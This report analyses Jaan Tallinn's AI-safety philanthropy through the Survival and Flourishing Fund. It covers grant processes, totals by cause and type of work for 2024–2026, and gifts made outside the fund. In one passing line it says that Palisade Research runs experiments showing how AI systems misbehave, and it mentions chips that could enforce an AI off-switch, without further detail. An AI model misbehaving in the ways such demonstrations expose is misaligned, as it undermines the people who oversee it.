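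Lightspeed Grants had its own Recommenders and ran alongside SFF's second round of 2023, with Tallinn as the largest Funder. Anyone could apply, even with a project outside its focus areas, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. Applicants who needed money quickly could also ask for a "venture grant", which SFF's Speculators funded from their budgets. Many of the awards went to small research projects, some for as little as $1,000.

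Lightspeed decided its grant amounts first, and SFF considered them to avoid overfunding groups that had applied to both. At Tallinn's request, SFF included $9.62 million from Lightspeed in its announced total of $21.29 million. SFF mentioned no further Lightspeed round in its 2024 and 2025 announcements, so this route may no longer be open to new applicants.

Tallinn also makes gifts on his own. Before the same 2023 round finished, he gave $1 million to physicist Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The S-process later recommended $223,000 for the group, but the gift remained $1 million. SFF has no application procedure for gifts like this.

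He is also one of several donors to the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, announced the fund in 2023 to pay for independent safety research. Researchers apply when the fund issues a call for proposals, and its own administrators select the projects. Applying to SFF doesn't count as applying to this fund.

### What the published rules leave open

The rules set out who can approve an applicant, in what order, and on what conditions. They are less useful for explaining why a particular applicant succeeded or failed. SFF publishes how much each track recommended for an organisation, but not what each Recommender contributed or how much Tallinn changed at the end. A low figure could mean that the Recommenders had doubts, that someone else had already paid, or that Tallinn adjusted the amount.

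The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) partly reveals the hidden functions, because SFF used them to simulate a larger budget. With another $5 million, SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would have received $780,000 more and MIRI only $30,000 more. The grant recommended for MIRI was already more than twice SecureBio's, so the Recommenders may have thought MIRI had less use for extra money.

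Conflicts of interest are also hard for outsiders to check. Nate Soares of MIRI was a Main Track Recommender in the round that recommended $1.6 million for MIRI. In 2021, Recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about an organisation but could not fund it. Freedom Track Recommenders, who did not include Soares, recommended all but $46,000 of MIRI's total, which is consistent with such a rule. But three of the twelve Recommenders that year were anonymous, as are the Initiative Committee's voters, so outsiders cannot check them for conflicts.

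Recommenders may publish their own figures if they protect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues. An applicant who wants to know why their application failed may learn more from a Recommender's published figures than from the rules.

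## What the grant records show

In 2025, SFF's Recommenders directed $34.33 million of Tallinn's money, well above the $10–20 million SFF had estimated. Most of SFF's earlier rounds also exceeded their estimates. For example, SFF reports that it expected to distribute $10 million in the first half of 2023 and distributed $21 million. Most of the 2025 excess came from the three Freedom Track Recommenders, who directed about $10 million more than the maximum SFF had planned for their track.

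### The 2025 round by cause

An outside analyst looked at the websites of the 89 recipients and assigned each organisation to one or two causes, based only on its work in the previous two years because many former grantees had recently switched to AI. For each cause, the analyst calculated a minimum from the grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly on it, and a maximum that also included the full grants to organisations that worked on it partly. The analyst's best guess was the average of the two.

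| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2M | $30.6M | $29.4M |
| Biosecurity | $2.3M | $2.9M | $2.6M |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03M | $0.3M | $0.2M |
| Various | $1.3M | $2.9M | $2.1M |

AI received about 86 percent of the money, and at least 82 percent by the analyst's strictest count. The minimum figure for biosecurity matches the total of two grants: $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $754,000 for SecureBio. The "various" category includes fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics.

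The analyst thought SFF had supported a wider mix of causes in the past, including more work on nuclear war, but had not counted earlier years as carefully. A rougher count for 2024 put AI at 71 percent but left about $2.7 million unsorted, including a grant to MIRI. If all of that money went to AI work, the 2024 share would be 84 percent. The two counts are therefore weak evidence that AI's share rose between 2024 and 2025.

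A count by cause also can't show whether Tallinn's grants reflect his interest in restricting AI, because the AI category includes both laboratories that study how models work and groups that lobby for a ban on building them.

### Policy, research and public information

The table below divides the 20 largest AI grants of 2025, using the amounts that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced. Together they come to $18.58 million, or about 63 percent of the analyst's AI total. Each grant goes entirely into one group, according to the organisation's main work:

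- Policy and advocacy means studying, drafting or campaigning for rules on AI.
- Technical research means running experiments on AI systems, developing theory about them, or training people to do so.
- Forecasting and public information means predictions, journalism and demonstrations for a wide audience.

| Group | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and advocacy | AI Policy Institute $1,635,000; MIRI $1,607,000; RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center $1,022,000; Foundation for American Innovation $777,000; Center for AI Safety Action Fund $772,000; Centre for the Governance of AI $756,000; Oxford China Policy Lab $719,000; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy $572,000; Centre for Long-Term Resilience $565,000; Encode $516,000 | $8.94M |
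| Technical research | Palisade Research $1,133,000; PIBBSS $1,014,000; FAR AI $919,000; ACS Research $706,000; Eisenstat Research Program $593,000; METR $548,000 | $4.91M |
| Forecasting and public information | AI Futures Project $2,035,000; Tarbell Center for AI Journalism $783,000; Civic AI Security Program $600,000 | $3.42M |
| Other | Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, $1,311,000 | $1.31M |

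The table leaves out two recipients that received enough money to qualify. Metaculus ($750,000) hosts forecasts on many subjects besides AI, and SFF's entry for Medronho ($564,000) gives no indication of what it does.

Policy and advocacy received 48 percent of this money, nearly twice as much as technical research. Two of the classifications are debatable. MIRI began as a technical research group but now mostly argues for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. If it were counted as technical research, the share for policy and advocacy would fall to 39 percent. Palisade runs experiments on AI systems, partly to show the public and politicians how these systems can misbehave. If it were counted as public information, that category would be larger than technical research.

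The difference between policy and research is even larger for money without conditions. About 69 percent of the money for technical research was in matching pledges, compared with 30 percent of the money for policy work. If none of these organisations raised anything from other donors, the policy groups would still receive $6.25 million and the technical groups $1.54 million. But applicants asked for the matching pledges, so this gap doesn't show that the Recommenders had more confidence in policy work.

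The Freedom Track's unexpectedly large budget did not shift the round's funding towards policy. Its Recommenders supplied about 54 percent of the money for the ten policy groups and 53 percent for the six technical ones. They supplied nearly all of the grants to MIRI and Encode, but also nearly all of those to ACS Research and PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety.

### Did policy's share grow?

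The next table applies the same rule to the 20 largest AI grants of 2024. It uses the Recommenders' amounts, even where an applicant had already received a larger speculation grant, and leaves out a grant for a Berkeley professor whose work is hard to classify.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and advocacy | $5.06M (45%) | $8.94M (48%) |
| Technical research | $3.69M (32%) | $4.91M (26%) |
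| Forecasting and public information | $1.03M (9%) | $3.42M (18%) |
| Other | $1.58M (14%) | $1.31M (7%) |

The 2024 policy group consists of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Safe AI Forum, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Simon Institute, the Center for AI Policy, and university programmes at Brown and Cambridge. The technical group consists of the Center for AI Safety, MATS, Palisade, FAR AI, Timaeus, Basis and Apart Research. Tarbell and the AI Futures Project make up the third group. The remaining money went to Lightcone, the AI Objectives Institute and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which regrants its share.

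Spending on policy rose by about three-quarters, but so did the money available. Policy's share grew by only three percentage points, which is too little to mean much, since reclassifying MIRI alone would turn the rise into a fall. The Center for AI Safety is also hard to classify because its work includes public awareness and policy. Policy was already the largest group by the 2024 round, so any big shift towards it probably came earlier.

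Funding for forecasting and public information grew more clearly, mostly because of one organisation, the AI Futures Project. It received $505,000 in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and four times as much in 2025. In between, it published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI advances very quickly. In a comment on Tallinn's overview for 2024, someone from the project thanked him for helping to start it.

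Grants to individual organizations changed much more than the shares did. MIRI's rose from $54,000 to $1,607,000 and the AI Policy Institute's from $142,000 to $1,635,000, while the Center for AI Safety's fell from $1,146,000 to $289,000. Some of these changes are smaller when Tallinn's other funding routes are included. SFF's Initiative Committee gave the AI Policy Institute another $300,000 in 2024, so its funding from Tallinn rose less than fourfold rather than more than elevenfold.

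### Grants for the six restrictive measures

SFF describes most of its grants only as "general support", so it is usually impossible to match a grant to a particular measure on Tallinn's list. The AI Policy Institute, for instance, could have spent SFF's money on liability laws, labelling or neither.

The grants match Tallinn's priorities most clearly in work on computer chips that can enforce limits on their own use, which could support an off-switch or a speed limit. In 2024, SFF ran a separate $4.1 million round for this hardware. Tallinn contributed $2.70 million, the Future of Life Institute $1.0 million and the investor Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The Initiative Committee spent another $900,000 of Tallinn's money on prototypes, bringing his total for this hardware that year to $3.6 million.

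SFF did not list hardware as the purpose of any grant in its main 2025 round. In 2026, it listed $274,000 from Tallinn for TamperSec's "hardware security for AI verification" and $92,000 for Ulyssean's verification and security tools. Judging by SFF's descriptions, Tallinn's spending on this hardware peaked in 2024, though other grants labeled as general support may have paid for similar work.

The grants that come closest to matching Tallinn's liability priority went to two legal groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and its European counterpart, the Legal Safety Lab. Their combined funding from Tallinn rose from $251,000 in 2025 to $1.23 million in 2026, of which $262,000 depended on matching donations. Lawyers can use existing law against a reckless company, but that is different from persuading a legislature to pass a new liability law.

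MIRI's campaign for an international halt is close to Tallinn's proposal for a global off-switch. AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research, which received $328,000 in 2025, help to write AI standards, which a certification scheme for data centres would need. None of the names or purposes in the 2025 and 2026 lists clearly relates to labelling requirements or veto committees. The grants fit Tallinn's general interest in restricting AI better than they fit his six specific proposals.

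### The 2026 results

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published its results for 2026. The listed grants add up to $34.1 million from Tallinn, including $9.0 million in matching pledges, and $29.0 million from a second large donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn's part alone exceeded the $14–28 million that SFF had estimated for the main round.

Tallinn's largest grants were $2.73 million for Oath Technologies, $2.20 million for METR and $2.05 million for Atlas Computing. Nearly two-thirds of METR's money was conditional on matching donations.

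The most striking grant for restricting AI went to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt training of the most powerful AI systems. It received $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz, and Tallinn gave another $38,000 to PauseAI's German branch. PauseAI had received $20,000 through Lightspeed Grants in the second half of 2023. Two other projects for a moratorium on AI received $118,900 between them, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A pause would go further than most of the measures on Tallinn's list. PauseAI also relies on public campaigning, which Tallinn's critic urged him in 2025 to support.

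Even so, the two PauseAI grants made up only about 3 percent of Tallinn's money in the round, and many of the policy groups that did well in 2025 received much less from him in 2026. The ten in the table above received $8.94 million in 2025 and $2.52 million in 2026. Five of them received no grant for their own work in 2026: the AI Policy Institute, RAND's center, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and MIRI, which appears in that year's list only as the charity receiving money for two other projects. SFF doesn't publish the reasons. The groups may not have applied or may have found money elsewhere, or the new Recommenders may have thought less of them.

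Moskovitz's arrival makes Tallinn's grants harder to interpret. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received $10,000 from Tallinn and $465,000 from Moskovitz. SecureBio and SecureDNA together received $61,000 from Tallinn, down from $2.25 million the year before, but $1.56 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn may have lost interest in biosecurity, or he may have been happy to let another donor pay for it. The combined figure better reflects how well an organisation did in the round, but it is harder to infer Tallinn's priorities from it.

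Some of the 2026 grants have little obvious connection to existential risk. Tallinn gave Pronomos Capital Management $250,000 for work on self-governing jurisdictions, including education and advocacy. This grant fits the Freedom Track's aims better than the early statement's focus on projects that explicitly address existential risks.

### Climate, animals and human enhancement

SFF planned to distribute about 30 percent of its 2026 funding through three smaller rounds, which it calls theme rounds.

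In his early statement, Tallinn said he would probably pass on popular causes because they would distract him from existential risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund said it wanted to support a wider range of organisations, including some that had not done well in its earlier rounds. Its organisers argued that "an ethos of compassion and humanity" was essential to a future in which humans and other sentient beings flourish.

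The human self-enhancement round is the easiest to reconcile with Tallinn's concerns. The organisers worry that AI could replace humanity and hope that people with greater intelligence could keep pace with it. The round covers technical research and philosophical work on how people should use such technologies. But enhancement may come too late to help if the technology takes decades and powerful AI arrives much sooner.

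Animal welfare is less directly connected to AI risk. The organisers are highly confident that animals are sentient, and think that how people treat animals now could influence the values AI systems acquire through laws, norms and training. But applicants do not need to work on AI. A project on alternative proteins could qualify because it helps animals, even if it has no effect on how AI develops.

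Climate change is the hardest to reconcile with Tallinn's early statement, in which he used global warming as an example of a problem too diffuse to make easy progress on. The organisers reply, in effect, that carbon emissions are relatively easy to measure. That helps a donor tell whether a project is working, but the emissions still come from just as many factories, farms and households. The organisers acknowledge that AI's effect on the environment is currently tiny, but they think it could become much larger, through either cleaner energy or higher demand for power.

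Each round has its own Recommenders with experience of the subject, which partly answers Tallinn's earlier objection because he can fund climate work without spending much time evaluating it. The money still has an opportunity cost, because he could have put it into the main round. These explanations come from the organisers and may not be Tallinn's own reasons for funding the rounds.

SFF expected to announce the theme-round results by the end of November 2026, but its list does not yet identify any grants from those rounds. SFF labels every 2026 grant "SFF-2026", whereas in 2024 it labeled the hardware round separately. The main list contains a few grants on similar subjects, such as $70,000 from Tallinn for the Earth Species Project, which studies animal communication. These grants don't show how much the theme rounds will distribute.

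### What SFF's list leaves out

Tallinn has said about half of his philanthropy is missing from SFF's list, but that share appears smaller in the published totals. The table compares SFF's announced totals with the endpoint grants Tallinn reported. The SFF figure for 2024 includes the hardware round and the Initiative Committee.

| Year | SFF total | Tallinn's endpoint grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5.4M | $4.3M |
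| 2021 | $19.4M | $22M |
| 2022 | $18.1M | $23M |
| 2023 | $42.3M | $44M |
| 2024 | $40.6M | $51M |

SFF's totals sometimes include other donors' money, which helps explain how its 2020 figure could be higher than Tallinn's. In the second half of 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute contributed about $1.5 million.

Most of Tallinn's share can be separated out for 2024. He funded the $19.86 million main round and contributed $2.70 million to the hardware round and $16.6 million through the Initiative Committee. These total $39.2 million, leaving $11.8 million, or 23 percent, of his reported $51 million unexplained.

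Late payments probably don't account for much of the difference. When Tallinn reported his grants for the first quarter of 2025, he left out "2024 grants that were slow to disburse", so he seems to count a grant in the year he made it. The unexplained money could include direct gifts, like the $1 million he gave to Max Tegmark's group in 2023, and contributions to other funds. Tallinn's "about half" may also be a loose estimate, or may include money that he does not count as endpoint grants. Readers can check the itemised list on his website, since SFF's list doesn't include gifts made outside its process.

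The gap may be larger in later years. In 2024 the Initiative Committee distributed almost as much as the main round, but SFF lists no grants from the committee after that year. If it has kept giving at that rate, the 2025 and 2026 lists omit many of the grants that Tallinn was most directly involved in choosing.
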